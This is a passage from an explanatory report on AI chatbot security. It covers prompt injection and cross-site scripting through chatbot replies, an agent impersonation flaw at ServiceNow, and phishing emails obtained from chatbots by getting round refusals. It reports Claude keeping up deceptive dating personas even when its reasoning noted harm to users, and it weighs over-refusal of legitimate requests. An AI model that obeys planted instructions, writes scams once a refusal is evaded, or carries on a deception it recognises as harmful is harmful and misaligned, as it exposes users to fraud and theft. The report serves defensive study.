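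"Confused deputy" seems the most useful description, and it is compatible with Meta's. Comparing the addresses should have stopped the assistant from using its authority for a stranger. Meta plans to run this check in ordinary software before any reset begins, which would stop this attack however persuasive the hacker is. Willison's limit would still be worth having in case the check fails again.

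The repair, comparing addresses, makes recovery harder for honest owners who can no longer open the registered mailbox. They will need some other proof of ownership, and account recovery standards cover which proofs are good enough.

### Chatbot replies that run as code

The second route does not change the victim's password or email address. It uses the fact that the victim is already signed in.

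A web page contains text for the browser to display and code for it to run. When a website shows something a stranger wrote, it has to convert the characters that mark code so that the browser displays them as plain text. If the developers forget this step, the stranger can slip code into the page, and the browser will run it with the access of whoever is viewing it. This attack is called cross-site scripting (XSS), and it is much older than chatbots.

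The code may try to steal the session cookie, data that the browser sends with every request to show that the user has signed in. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without a password. 2FA often doesn't prevent this, because the owner has already completed it.

The old fault can also occur in a chatbot's replies. A model can copy code from a customer's message or a document into its reply, or write new code on request. A developer who carefully converts customers' messages may still display the model's replies unconverted because they come from the company's own system.

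In July 2025, researchers at Cybernews, a technology news site, found this fault in Lena, the computer maker Lenovo's customer service chatbot. ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo's customer service AI chatbot* reports that a single 400-character message made Lena produce a reply containing code. An attacker would gain little by running the code in their own chat window, but they could ask Lena for a human, which opened the conversation in an employee's browser. The code could then also capture the employee's session cookie, according to the Cybernews report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

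The attacker could then have entered Lenovo's support system as that employee and read other customers' conversations. The researchers said it might also be possible to run commands on Lenovo's systems and move further into its network, but they did not report doing either. None of these reports describes an actual theft.

Cybernews told Lenovo about the flaw on the day it was found. Lenovo acknowledged the report on August 6 and had mitigated the flaw by August 18. It also confirmed to SC UK that the chatbot had a cross-site scripting vulnerability. Lena's replies were not converted into harmless text. The researchers advised companies to treat everything that enters or leaves a chatbot as dangerous until software has verified it.

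### A bank assistant and two one-cent payments

An attacker could reach other people through Lena only if the chat was handed over to an employee. A bank's assistant could be used to attack customers more directly, because it read text that strangers could send them.

Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (August 10, 2026) describes the new AI assistant at the security company's own business bank, which it does not name. The assistant could read customer data and start actions such as adding a payee. Within two minutes of first using it, a researcher had code running in the bank's page. A safeguard blocked one attempt, but a rewritten version got through.

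At that stage the researcher had attacked only his own session. To attack a customer the same way, a criminal would have had to persuade the customer to paste strange text into the chat. The company therefore looked for text that a customer's assistant would read anyway, and tried two sources.

One file was a PDF invoice containing code that a person would not see. Businesses receive PDF invoices every day, and this bank's customers could upload them to the assistant to set up payments. When the researchers uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the payee, the code ran in the customer's session.

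The other was the reference line of a bank transfer. The researchers sent two one-cent payments, with part of the material in each reference. European payment rules don't allow these references to contain the characters that mark code, so the attack would be very unlikely to work on an ordinary page. But a language model can rewrite what it reads, and this one restored the missing characters in its reply. A filter checking the incoming references would have found no working code in them.

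The invoice demonstration is the stronger of the two. In the video of the transfers, the researchers' own message to the assistant repeated some of the instructions, because they were wary of sending many suspicious payments through a live bank. So the video doesn't fully show that an ordinary question about the month's transactions would have been enough, although the researchers believe it would.

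In both cases the code only fetched the customer's email address from the bank's systems and sent it out, but it could have made other requests in the customer's name. The researchers say the bank's additional authentication was the only remaining barrier to emptying the account. A second factor is useful here if the bank asks for it again before each payment, since the customer has already passed the check at sign-in.

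The bank at first classified the flaw as one that affected only the user's own session. That is reasonable for a customer who types code into a chat window, but the bank overlooked that the assistant also read invoices and payment references, which anyone could have written. It accepted this after some clarification.

Positive Security reported the flaw on July 13. The bank acknowledged it on the afternoon of July 15 and announced a fix about two and a half hours later. A retest suggested that the page now always converted the assistant's replies into plain text. This remedy is dependable because it works regardless of what the model writes. A payment reference could still mislead the model in other ways, for example by making it give a wrong answer or misuse one of its tools.

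The bank also lacked a content security policy, a list of the outside sites from which the browser may load code for a page. The policy provides a second defense if the conversion fails, though a single bad entry can make it ineffective.

### A ChatGPT flaw that needed no persuasion

Attackers could have bypassed ChatGPT's content security policy through a flaw that the security firm Parameter Labs published in October 2026. Willison (2026) explains how the flaw worked in *How We Took Over ChatGPT Accounts*.

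ChatGPT can show small interactive pages within a conversation. Because their code may come from anyone, OpenAI runs them in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the page with no access to the user's account. A component for typing mathematics, which OpenAI had taken from an outside library, accepted messages from inside the sandbox and inserted their contents into the main page. OpenAI's policy allowed the main page to run code only from listed sites, but YouTube was on the list, and one of its services could be made to return code chosen by an attacker.

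An attacker could use this to prepare a link to a shared ChatGPT conversation. If another signed-in user opened it, the code could send out that person's private data or act on their behalf. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 bounty, which Willison thought was a bit low for such a serious flaw.

The victim's experience would have been much like that of the bank's customer. At the bank, the attacker had to get the assistant to put a stranger's code into its reply, but this was unnecessary with ChatGPT because the faults were in the sandbox and the list of permitted sites. Users would have been just as exposed even if the model had resisted every prompt injection.

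ChatGPT has had faults of this kind since its early months. In 2023, SecurityWeek reported that researchers had found ways to make the site store private responses where an outsider could fetch them. One of these allowed account takeover. After OpenAI fixed it, a second researcher bypassed the fix and could read other users' chats, and OpenAI fixed that too. A chatbot's website can have any fault that other websites have, and a deployer who tests only the model will miss these faults.

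### ServiceNow and the claimed email address

Getting a user's identity from the signed-in session only helps if the system has properly established that identity. ServiceNow's chatbot acted with a particular user's permissions, but an outsider could choose which user.

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use for internal requests, such as ordering a laptop or reporting a fault. Employees can reach its chatbot, Virtual Agent, from other programs such as Slack. For each message sent this way, ServiceNow checks a secret from the connecting program to verify that the program is approved, and links the sender to an account so that the chatbot can act with that person's permissions.

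In October 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni found that both checks were inadequate in connections ServiceNow had added for AI agents. The secret was the same for every customer, so anyone who learned it could contact the chatbot of any organisation where these connections were active. To link a message to an account, the system asked only for an email address. Colleagues, suppliers and readers of a company's website may know an employee's email address, so providing it doesn't prove who is writing.

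With the older chatbot, this flaw would have done limited damage. Costello judged that an attacker could have messaged support staff in somebody else's name but not seen the reply. The AI agents made the flaw much more serious. ServiceNow supplied an example agent that could create any kind of record, including user accounts. Costello impersonated an administrator, got the agent to create a new account with full administrative rights, and logged in to it. The attack didn't require the real administrator's password or second factor because it bypassed the normal sign-in.

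The request appeared to come from an administrator and was for something administrators may do, so the model had no basis for refusing it. Unlike prompt injection, which manipulates a model through the text it is given, this deception had succeeded before the model processed any text.

The agent was set to ask for confirmation before creating a record, and it did. But it asked the person in the conversation, who was the attacker, and the attacker could approve the request without seeing it. An approval step protects the real administrator only if the request reaches them, for instance through a separate channel.

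ServiceNow described the flaw more cautiously. According to the public record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), it could let an outsider impersonate a user and do whatever that user is entitled to do. TechInformed's *The BodySnatcher breach that wasn't*, which takes its title from AppOmni's name for the attack, describes this as the safest basis for judging a company's exposure. The two descriptions do not really conflict, because an attacker's access would have depended on the user being impersonated, ranging from little for a junior employee to almost everything for an administrator.

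ServiceNow rated the vulnerability's severity at 9.3 out of 10. AppOmni called it the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found to date, but the company sells protection for ServiceNow's agents, so its claim deserves some caution. The Hacker News' *ServiceNow Patches Critical AI Platform* (2026) found no evidence of exploitation, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded none in January 2026. This is reassuring but not conclusive. Costello told TechInformed that the conversation logs do not show whether the user was an impostor, so an investigator would have to look for other signs, such as an unfamiliar network address.

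Costello reported the flaw on October 23, 2025, and a week later ServiceNow had repaired most of the systems it hosts and informed its customers. Organisations that run the software themselves had to install the update. ServiceNow replaced the shared credentials and removed the example agent.

Costello thinks these repairs fix only one instance of a wider problem, since customers can build equally powerful agents and connect them just as insecurely. He recommends reviewing new agents before use, switching off those that nobody needs, and above all requiring a second authentication factor before the system links an outside person to an account. He warns that choosing that option in the settings is not enough, because the script that does the linking must also carry out the check.

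## Fraud written or delivered by chatbots

The ServiceNow attack required nothing from the administrator whom Costello impersonated, but fraud works only if the victim clicks a link, types in a password or sends money. Its success therefore depends heavily on how convincing the message is and who seems to have sent it.

People use "fraud content" to mean two things. In the first, a user gets a chatbot to write a scam and then sends it, perhaps from a fake profile or a throwaway email address. In the second, an attacker makes a company's own chatbot deliver the scam to a third person, who believes it mostly because they trust the company, so the text can be fairly crude.

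Fraud written by a chatbot and fraud delivered through one also need different defences. The model provider can close the user's account or have the model refuse to write a scam, though the user may try to get round the refusal with a jailbreak. A scam that arrives through a company's chatbot is mainly the company's problem, because the company decides what the chatbot may send, to whom, and how outside text appears on the screen.

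### A phishing test on older volunteers

Reuters reporters asked the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI to write phishing emails aimed at older people for *We set out to craft a phishing scam*, published in September 2025. Grok wrote one when asked. The others mostly refused when the purpose was plain, but the reporters eventually got emails from all of them.

The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused a request to cheat older people out of their life savings, then fulfilled the same request a few minutes later in a new session. Gemini refused one journalist and helped another with a similar request on the same day.

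The reporters generated several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to deceive. They worked with Fred Heiding, a phishing researcher at Harvard, to test these on 108 older volunteers. They found the volunteers through two Californian organisations for older people, a large community in the south and a computer club in the north, and described the project as a behavioral study on emails. They left out Gemini's emails because 108 people were too few to test six chatbots.

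Heiding and Lermen (2025) report in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* that each volunteer received one to three emails. Twelve people, or 11 percent, clicked the link, which led to a page explaining the study.

| Chatbot that wrote the email | Emails sent | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Meta AI | 91 | 8 |
| Grok | 83 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 40 | 0 |
| ChatGPT | 33 | 0 |
| Claude | 22 | 1 |

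*Results by chatbot, from Heiding and Lermen. The rows add up to 269 emails, although the paper gives the total as 268.*

Reuters warns that the study wasn't designed to compare the chatbots, and the numbers in the table are too small to rank them. If every email had the same 4.5 percent chance of a click, a batch of 33 would still draw no clicks about 22 percent of the time.

The 11 percent is also easy to misread because it counts people, most of whom received more than one email. Reuters compares it with a figure from the security company Proofpoint, whose clients send test scams to their own employees: 5.8 percent of those emails succeeded. Counted by email, the volunteers clicked 4.5 percent of the time, slightly less often than the employees.

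The study included no emails written by people, so it can't show whether chatbots make phishing more persuasive. In an earlier study of university students led by Heiding, ChatGPT's emails got clicks about as often as human ones. If that holds generally, chatbots help criminals mainly by cutting costs, because they can produce many variations of an email almost for free.

Choosing the most persuasive emails probably raised the click rate, but the volunteers knew they were in a study about emails and received several within a few days, which may have made them more careful. A click is only the first step of a fraud, and the researchers took no money or bank details, so it is unclear how many of the twelve would have lost anything.

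Heiding and Lermen measured refusals separately by sending 40 requests to each of six models. Ten were open requests for phishing, and the other 30 used three ways of avoiding a refusal, such as leaving out the criminal purpose. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 helped least often. The other four, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, each complied at least 70 percent of the time with one or more of the four kinds of request. The researchers counted a phishing email with a disclaimer as compliance, which seems right, since a fraudster can delete the disclaimer.

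After Reuters contacted Google, the company said it had retrained Gemini but declined to describe the changes. All the commercial providers have since released newer models, so these 2025 refusal rates may not apply to current models.

### Scam networks and closed accounts

Organised criminals were already using chatbots when the test took place. Three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia told Reuters they routinely used ChatGPT there to translate, role-play and write credible answers to victims' questions.

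OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes two fraud networks, both very likely in Cambodia, whose accounts the company had banned. One ran a fake dating service for Indonesian men. Paid advertisements on social media led to a chatbot that posed as a receptionist and sent the men on to Telegram. Scammers using ChatGPT then talked them into paying for a series of invented tasks. The other network posed as law firms and the FBI's internet crime centre, and offered to recover money that people had already lost to fraud.

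Much of these networks' use of ChatGPT was for ordinary office work. The fake lawyers used it mostly to translate messages to and from their targets. The dating network also used it to analyse its accounts, write daily reports and translate between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. In isolated cases, users asking for tax advice gave their occupation as "scammer".

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (July 31, 2026) describes another Cambodian network, which OpenAI began investigating after a lead from WhatsApp. Its members ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and posed as police to collect invented fines. They used ChatGPT to write messages and to generate forged passports and legal notices. Some of the people using ChatGPT may have been victims themselves, since the conversations mentioned workers' debts, apparent detention and attempts to escape.

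The harm is hard to measure because OpenAI's evidence is largely what the scammers typed into ChatGPT, and they may have exaggerated. Their messages suggest that the dating network dealt with hundreds of targets at a time and took in thousands of dollars a day, and that the July network may have contacted hundreds of people. OpenAI couldn't verify the losses in either case.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a case that involved far more people. A studio in China ran more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human, but Claude ran about three in four of the profiles. Over two weeks in April, Anthropic found more than 4,700 of these personas, which had talked to at least 25,000 people and accounted for roughly 2.36 million messages. Users who used up their quota of messages and matches had to buy more. The studio also hired real people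 for live video calls, which helped convince users that the other profiles were real.

In this case, the deployer committed the fraud. The studio's system prompt read like one for an ordinary role-play or companion product, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange that Anthropic sampled. In a few, Claude mentioned the harm in its written reasoning, for example when a user had disclosed a serious illness, but continued the pretence in its reply. Better resistance to prompt injection would not have helped these users, since a model that follows its deployer's instructions more faithfully is also more useful to a dishonest deployer.

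Anthropic banned the accounts and passed details to Apple, Google and other AI companies. The 25,000 figure is the number of people who talked to a persona. Anthropic does not report how many of them paid or how much they lost.

### Phishing inside a trusted answer

The scammers in these cases had to build trust from nothing, using fake profiles and long conversations. An attacker who can get a message into a trusted assistant's answer can skip that work.

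In *ChatGPhish*, published on May 29, 2026, the security company Permiso demonstrated an attack on people who ask ChatGPT to summarise the web page they are reading. If an attacker has planted instructions in the page, ChatGPT's answer may begin with an accurate summary and end with a false security alert about the user's account, including a working link to the attacker's site. Nothing in the answer shows that the link came from the page.

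This is indirect prompt injection, but it was much more useful to an attacker because ChatGPT turned text from a stranger's page into clickable links and automatically loaded images from outside servers. Permiso used such an image to show a QR code. Someone who scans the code with a phone bypasses the protections on their computer, such as the browser's preview of a link's address or a password manager that notices the wrong site. Loading the image also gave the attacker the user's IP address and the time of the answer. EchoLeak could expose far more, since it could send out internal documents through an image address.

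Permiso used Firefox for the demonstration, but the browser only passes the page to ChatGPT and doesn't cause the problem. eWeek's *‘ChatGPhish’ Attack Turns ChatGPT Summaries Into Phishing Lures* (2026) adds that the attack does not compromise ChatGPT itself. The attacker would still need the user to follow the link and hand over a password or money.

Permiso reported the problem to OpenAI on April 29. OpenAI could not reproduce it at first, then classified a more detailed report as not applicable and later as a duplicate of an earlier report. Permiso's account describes no real victims and no fix. Ordinary software could remove much of the danger by labelling external links and blocking external images, whatever the model writes. The false alert would still appear as plain text, though, and some people would probably believe it.

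Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, summarises a finding from Intigriti's *Hacking AI customer service agents* that some chat-transcript features did not properly check who was asking, so an outsider could use them to send fraudulent email from a company's real support address.

Cryptographic proof of who sent a message is one of the better defences against ordinary phishing. Heiding and Lermen recommend it because a filter that judges only the text can't reliably tell what the sender intends. It would expose an email that falsely claims to come from a bank, but not a fraudulent email sent by the bank's own chatbot, because the bank really is the sender.

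### Do refusals reduce fraud?

The argument that commercial chatbots reduce fraud by refusing to help with it has three premises:

1. Criminals use these services to commit fraud.
2. A refusal costs them something, such as time, money or a worse text.
3. The substitutes are worse or more expensive.

If all three are true, refusals make fraud less profitable, and some of it should stop.

The evidence for the first premise is good. It comes from former scam workers and from OpenAI and Anthropic, which may want to appear vigilant but have little reason to invent criminal customers. The evidence doesn't show what share of all fraud involves a chatbot.

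The second premise is probably true, but refusals seem to add little work for a scammer. In the Reuters test, getting past a refusal sometimes took no more than a few minutes and a new session. If a model refused nine in ten requests at random, a scammer would need ten tries on average to get one email, which could go to thousands of people. Anthropic says Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operator who was building phishing pages and malware. Claude refused less consistently when the operator divided the work into smaller tasks.

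The dating apps ran for at least two weeks with almost no interruptions from refusals. A fake romance should be more vulnerable to refusals because it needs new messages every day, but most of those messages would look like normal conversation, which gives the model little reason to refuse.

An obvious objection to the third premise is that anyone can download a capable model and run it privately. DeepSeek v3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick can both be downloaded, and they were among the four models that often complied with Heiding and Lermen's requests. People who run their own copy can also train away any remaining refusals. Improvements to ChatGPT or Claude have no effect on models that criminals have already downloaded.

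Nobody seems to have directly compared what fraudsters earn with commercial models and with downloaded ones, and the indirect evidence is mixed. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes offenders who increasingly use several models. In a case that did not involve fraud, ChatGPT refused to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later status reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without it, according to OpenAI. This is evidence that offenders can easily switch models. However, the dating-app studio obtained Claude through resellers and kept rotating its access, while it used a small model from elsewhere for the easier job of suggesting short replies. It probably would not have gone to that trouble if a free model had worked just as well for the conversations.

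Another objection is that many of the requests give a model no reason to refuse. The fake lawyers, for example, most often used ChatGPT to translate messages, which is normally legitimate.

Defenders of commercial safeguards can reply that a provider can trace and close accounts, whereas nobody can trace or shut off a downloaded model. One translation does not prove fraud, but an account's history and registration details may reveal it. In OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), on suspected Chinese espionage, the address used to register a ChatGPT account had reportedly also been used to send phishing messages. Outside tips also help, as the WhatsApp lead shows, and Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the ways the company finds abuse.

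This is a good reply, though it supports closing accounts more than refusing requests. But companies usually close accounts after people have been cheated, and a determined offender can open new ones. In a biology case that Anthropic describes, a banned operator regained access within days. Neither company says what happened to the fraud networks' income after the bans, so readers cannot judge whether fraud fell.

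These efforts are also voluntary. Heiding and Lermen want governments to consider making them compulsory, with possible liability for losses caused by inadequate safeguards. According to Reuters, existing American laws on AI fraud generally target the perpetrators. A Texas law, for instance, criminalises scams that use AI-generated media but does not hold AI companies liable.

The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises unless a shortage of good text is what limits fraud. OpenAI found that targeted advertisements seemed to be a key reason the fake dating service reached people. A good advertising budget may help a scammer more than good text does.

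Refusals therefore probably deter some casual fraudsters who would give up after a few tries, but they are unlikely to do much against an organised network with staff, several models and spare accounts.

### An ordinary marketing email

A user might ask a chatbot for a short, friendly email inviting older people to join a local discount programme. Either a shop or a thief might send it, and the text is harmless in both cases. The only difference is where the link leads, and the user can add the link later.

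Providers allow marketing emails, so the thief doesn't need a jailbreak to get this one, and even a model that resisted every jailbreak would write it. The thief breaks the provider's rules by using the email for fraud.

Meta AI wrote a similar email for the Reuters test, telling the recipient that he might be eligible for a new programme of discounts for seniors. Thomas Gan, an 85-year-old retired physician, clicked on the link and could not explain why. "I don't really need a discount," he said.

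A provider could make its model refuse more often, but the model would then refuse more requests from honest shops and charities. Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team in 2022 and 2023, told Reuters that the built-in defences already often reject legitimate requests while accepting illegitimate ones. Providers also have a commercial reason not to make their models much stricter. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company with the least restrictive policies has an advantage in attracting users.

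A model that refused anything resembling a scam would also fail people who want to check whether a message is genuine. OpenAI found that people used its models to detect scams three times as often as to create them, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). The true ratio may be lower, since OpenAI can't count a scam that looks like an ordinary marketing email.

Checking who registered the web address and who receives the money distinguishes a thief from a real shop more easily than reading the text does. Heiding and Lermen suggest requiring people who buy domain names to prove their identity. Banks can also stop a suspicious payment without seeing the email that led to it. The Christmas before the study, Gan gave his card details in reply to a real phishing email about delivery fees for a package, and his bank blocked the $200 charge.

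## Access controls and limits built into the design

Gan's bank could block the $200 charge because the email that fooled him had no effect on the bank's software. The same principle can protect a chatbot's tools. The model works out what the customer wants and requests an action, but ordinary software that the conversation can't influence should decide whether to allow it.

Companies often leave these checks out because they never had to write them down. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom*, an essay prompted by the Instagram thefts, points out that much of a company's authorization used to depend on an employee's judgement. A support worker could refuse an odd request, so the account system carried out whatever she entered. A chatbot in her place passes requests to the same system, which still carries them out without checking them. The essay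 assumes that a support worker would have stopped the thefts, which is optimistic, since criminals fool support staff too. Still, it gives good advice, which is that companies should find out what the employee used to check and turn it into code before connecting a chatbot to anything important.

### What each control stops

The server identifies a signed-in customer by the secret in her session cookie, regardless of what she types into the chat. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, requires this secret to expire and to contain at least 64 random bits, too many to guess. A thief who steals the cookie gets past this control, and the fault in Lenovo's chatbot would have allowed such a theft.

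The software should check permission for each action and each record, not only at sign-in. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) recommends giving a chatbot at most its user's permissions and then reducing them as far as the task allows. One of the paper's examples is a booking assistant that can open only its own user's calendar.

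They would restrict the assistant further when it looks for free time, letting it see when events take place but not their descriptions. This removes private details that an attacker might want and a place where an attacker could plant instructions. It is a good example of least privilege because the assistant doesn't need the descriptions to find a free hour.

Credentials can be limited by time as well as by task. Stack Overflow suggests that a token issued for summarising a customer's open support tickets should not work for refunding her last order. If the token also expires within minutes, an attacker who obtains it has little time to use it. By contrast, the service accounts behind the Slack assistants that Beede tested had standing access broader than the employee's own.

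The remaining controls are simpler. Keeping the conversation history on the server prevents visitors from forging earlier messages. The deployer can treat the model's output as untrusted by converting any code in it to plain text before a browser displays it, and by checking any value in it before another program uses it. Restricting the output to a fixed format, such as a number or a choice from a list, leaves less room for harmful content. Access keys belong in the software that calls the tools, not in the prompt, where the model could reveal them.

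### A request to change a recovery email

Suppose a customer named Elena has signed in to a shop's website and asks the chatbot to use her new email address for account recovery.

The model calls a tool with one value, the new address. The tool has no field for an account name, so the model can't choose whose account to change. The server takes the account from Elena's session and checks whether she may change its recovery details. Because this change could give someone else control of the account, the shop also requires a fresh second factor. Elena enters a code from the app on her phone on a separate page outside the chat, so the model never receives it.

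The server then issues a credential that permits one change to one account within a few minutes. It sends a confirmation code to the new address and saves the address only after Elena has entered the code. It also sends a notice to her old address, and records the session and the message that led to the change so that someone can later trace and undo it.

NIST requires the confirmation code for a new recovery address, but the Instagram hackers passed a similar check. In this design, the code mainly catches typing mistakes. The evidence that Elena owns the account comes from the session and the second factor.

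| Check | Where it runs | If the model is completely deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Account taken from the session | Shop's server | The model can't select someone else's account |
| Permission for this action on this account | Account system | The system refuses anything Elena couldn't do herself |
| Fresh second factor | Separate sign-in page | Nothing changes until someone supplies the factor |
| Credential for one change, valid for minutes | Server that calls the tool | The model can't use it for a refund, or for anything the next day |
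| Code sent to the new address | Account system | An attacker who controls that address passes |
| Notice to the old address | Notification system | The change goes through, but Elena hears of it |
| History kept on the server | Shop's server | Visitors can't forge messages, but real ones can still mislead the model |
| Replies converted to plain text | Web page | Code in a reply doesn't run, but Elena may believe a false statement |
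| No keys in the prompt | Separate store for secrets | The model can reveal its whole prompt without revealing a key |

These checks are weaker if Elena's assistant reads something deceptive, such as an email with a planted instruction to change her recovery address. The identity and permission checks both pass because the session is hers. The request for a second factor then protects her only if she notices that she never asked for a change, so the page that asks for the code should also state the action and the new address.

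### NIST's rules for people who cannot sign in

Stack Overflow's essay includes a few lines of corrected code that reject a new recovery email unless the session belongs to the account's owner. This check works for an owner who is logged in, but it would have blocked everyone Meta's recovery tool was built for. Owners who are locked out have no session, so they need to prove their identity some other way.

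NIST recognises four ways to recover an account. The owner can use a recovery code that she saved when she opened the account, or receive a new one at an address already on file. A trusted friend whom she named in advance can receive a code for her. If she once proved her identity with documents, she can repeat part of that process. Codes sent to the owner must have at least six digits and must expire after 10 minutes if sent by text message, 24 hours if sent by email, or 21 days if sent by post within most of the United States.

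The proof required to recover an account depends on how well the account was protected. One code is enough for an account with only a password. An account with two-factor authentication needs two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a factor the owner still has, or a repeated identity check. The company must always notify the owner. If the recovery code went to the only notification address on file other than a postal one, the company must also send a letter. Otherwise, a thief who had taken over that address might be the only person to see the warning.

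NIST wrote these rules for US federal agencies, so Meta and the shop don't have to follow them, but they show what was wrong with Instagram's recovery chat. NIST lets the person choose among addresses already on file, whereas Meta's tool sent the link to an address the person had just supplied. The check Meta intended would have come close to the standard, because a link sent to the registered email address counts as a recovery code, and a user with two-factor authentication would still have needed the second factor to log in.

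A company can also estimate how likely a stranger is to guess a code, but nobody can make a similar calculation for how likely a convincing story is to sway a model. A six-digit code has a million possible combinations, so a stranger with ten guesses has a one in 100,000 chance of getting it right. NIST requires a limit on failed attempts.

NIST allows companies to add their own recovery methods, such as "interaction with a CSP agent", if they document a risk analysis. (A CSP, or credential service provider, is the organisation that manages the accounts.) The rules don't specify whether a chatbot counts as an agent, but they require a code or a recovery contact to recover an account whose owner never proved her identity. The safest reading is that a chatbot may guide the owner through recovery but may not replace the code.

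The drawback is that someone who has lost her password, her mailbox and her saved codes, and who never proved her identity, may lose the account for good. To make this rarer, NIST tells companies to allow at least two recovery addresses. It also accepts that recovery will be inconvenient and sometimes slow, whereas Meta was advertising replies in under five seconds.

### Six design patterns

The controls described so far mostly limit what the person in the chat can do. They don't help much when the user is authorized but the assistant reads text with malicious instructions in it. The booking assistant, for example, has to read hotel descriptions, and one of them might include an instruction to book the most expensive suite.

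Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the rule that once an assistant has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They doubt that a general-purpose assistant can follow this rule with current language models, so they describe six design patterns for assistants with narrower jobs.

The action selector is the most restrictive design. The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never receives their results. For example, a customer who wants a new password gets a link to the settings page, where the normal checks apply. A successful attack can only make the model choose the wrong action from the list.

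In a plan-then-execute design, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside text. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email the boss. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add another recipient, but it can change what the email says.

The map-reduce pattern gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which can return only a simple answer, such as whether the document is an invoice. Another step combines the answers. This suits a shop that summarises product reviews, because a malicious review can distort only its own entry, not the summaries of other products.

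The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, pairs a privileged model that has tools but never reads untrusted text with a quarantined model that reads the text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's answers, such as an email address, to a tool without seeing what they contain. In the code-then-execute pattern, the privileged model writes a complete program for the task, which ordinary software then runs.

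Context minimisation guards against instructions in the user's own message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of a customer who tries to talk a chatbot into a large discount on a car. The software turns the request into a search for current offers, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes a reply. This would probably have prevented the chatbot from agreeing to sell Bakke a Tahoe for one dollar, since his instructions would no longer have been in the model's context when it replied.

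They also apply the patterns to a furniture shop's customer service chatbot. A filter that accepts only questions about furniture is easy to get round because it classifies each message as a whole, so a visitor can combine a question about sofas with an unrelated request. They consider planted instructions a low risk for this chatbot, assuming its knowledge base contains no product reviews. Kaya and colleagues tested 15 plugins for this and found that all of them copied reviews automatically, so a shop would have to make sure reviews are excluded.

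### How CaMeL works

The best-known system of this kind is Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning), which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues presented in 2025. It combines the two-model design with a record of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of an assistant that has to find Bob's email address in a team channel and tell him about a meeting at three.

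1. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a short program for it. It has not read any messages from the channel.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and fetches the messages.
3. The quarantined model reads the messages and returns an address. The interpreter stores the address where the privileged model can't see it.
4. The interpreter labels the address with its source and with who may read it, and keeps track of anything derived from it.
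5. Before the message goes out, a policy examines the tool, the values and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. The policy is also ordinary code.

A planted instruction in the channel can't add a step to the program, because the program was written before the software fetched the messages. The instruction could still make the quarantined model return a stranger's address instead of Bob's, which the labels are meant to guard against. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) gives an altered recipient as an example of what CaMeL blocks. But a policy that blocks every address found in the channel would also block Bob's real one, so somebody still has to decide which sources to trust for which purpose.

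CaMeL calls its labels capabilities. Each label describes a piece of data, and the policy decides what the assistant may do with that data. Hardy's capabilities were a bit different because they gave a program permission to use a file.

### Benchmark results and lost tasks

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a set of 97 office, messaging, banking and travel tasks that they can run with or without planted attacks. *AgentSys* (2026) reports results for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model. In *CapLite*, Xu, Liu and Nakayama (2026) tested 15 models that anyone can download, most of them small. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested five commercial models on a version of AgentDojo that divides the work among several linked agents.

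| Test | Successful attacks without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AgentSys*, one model | 30.7% | 0% | 63.5% | 30.0% |
| Xu and colleagues, 15 models | 16.7% | 0.1% | 59.4% | 24.9% |
| Peters-Gill and colleagues, five models | 12.9% | 0.2% | not comparable | 21.6 points lower |

*The task result in the last row comes from a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks.*

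CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in every test. In Xu and colleagues' study, only 20 of 13,935 attacks succeeded, 17 of them against a single small model. But in the first two tests, the assistants completed fewer than half as many ordinary tasks with CaMeL as without it. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* says CaMeL keeps task performance comparable, which seems overstated for models like these.

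The performance loss from CaMeL depends heavily on the model, because the model must write a correct program without seeing the data. Many small models can't do this, and in 68 percent of cases one failed to produce a program that would run. For the two strongest models that Peters-Gill and colleagues tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the loss was 13.4 points. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, for which the loss may be smaller.

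Some of the loss comes from the design itself, because a program written in advance can't include a step that nobody foresaw. Often an assistant can only work out the next step after reading something, for example when a user asks it to do whatever a colleague's email requests. Most other defences have the same difficulty. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 34 of 41 can't handle tasks that depend on instructions in what the agent reads. It is hard to see how they could, since the software has little to distinguish a colleague's instructions from an attacker's.

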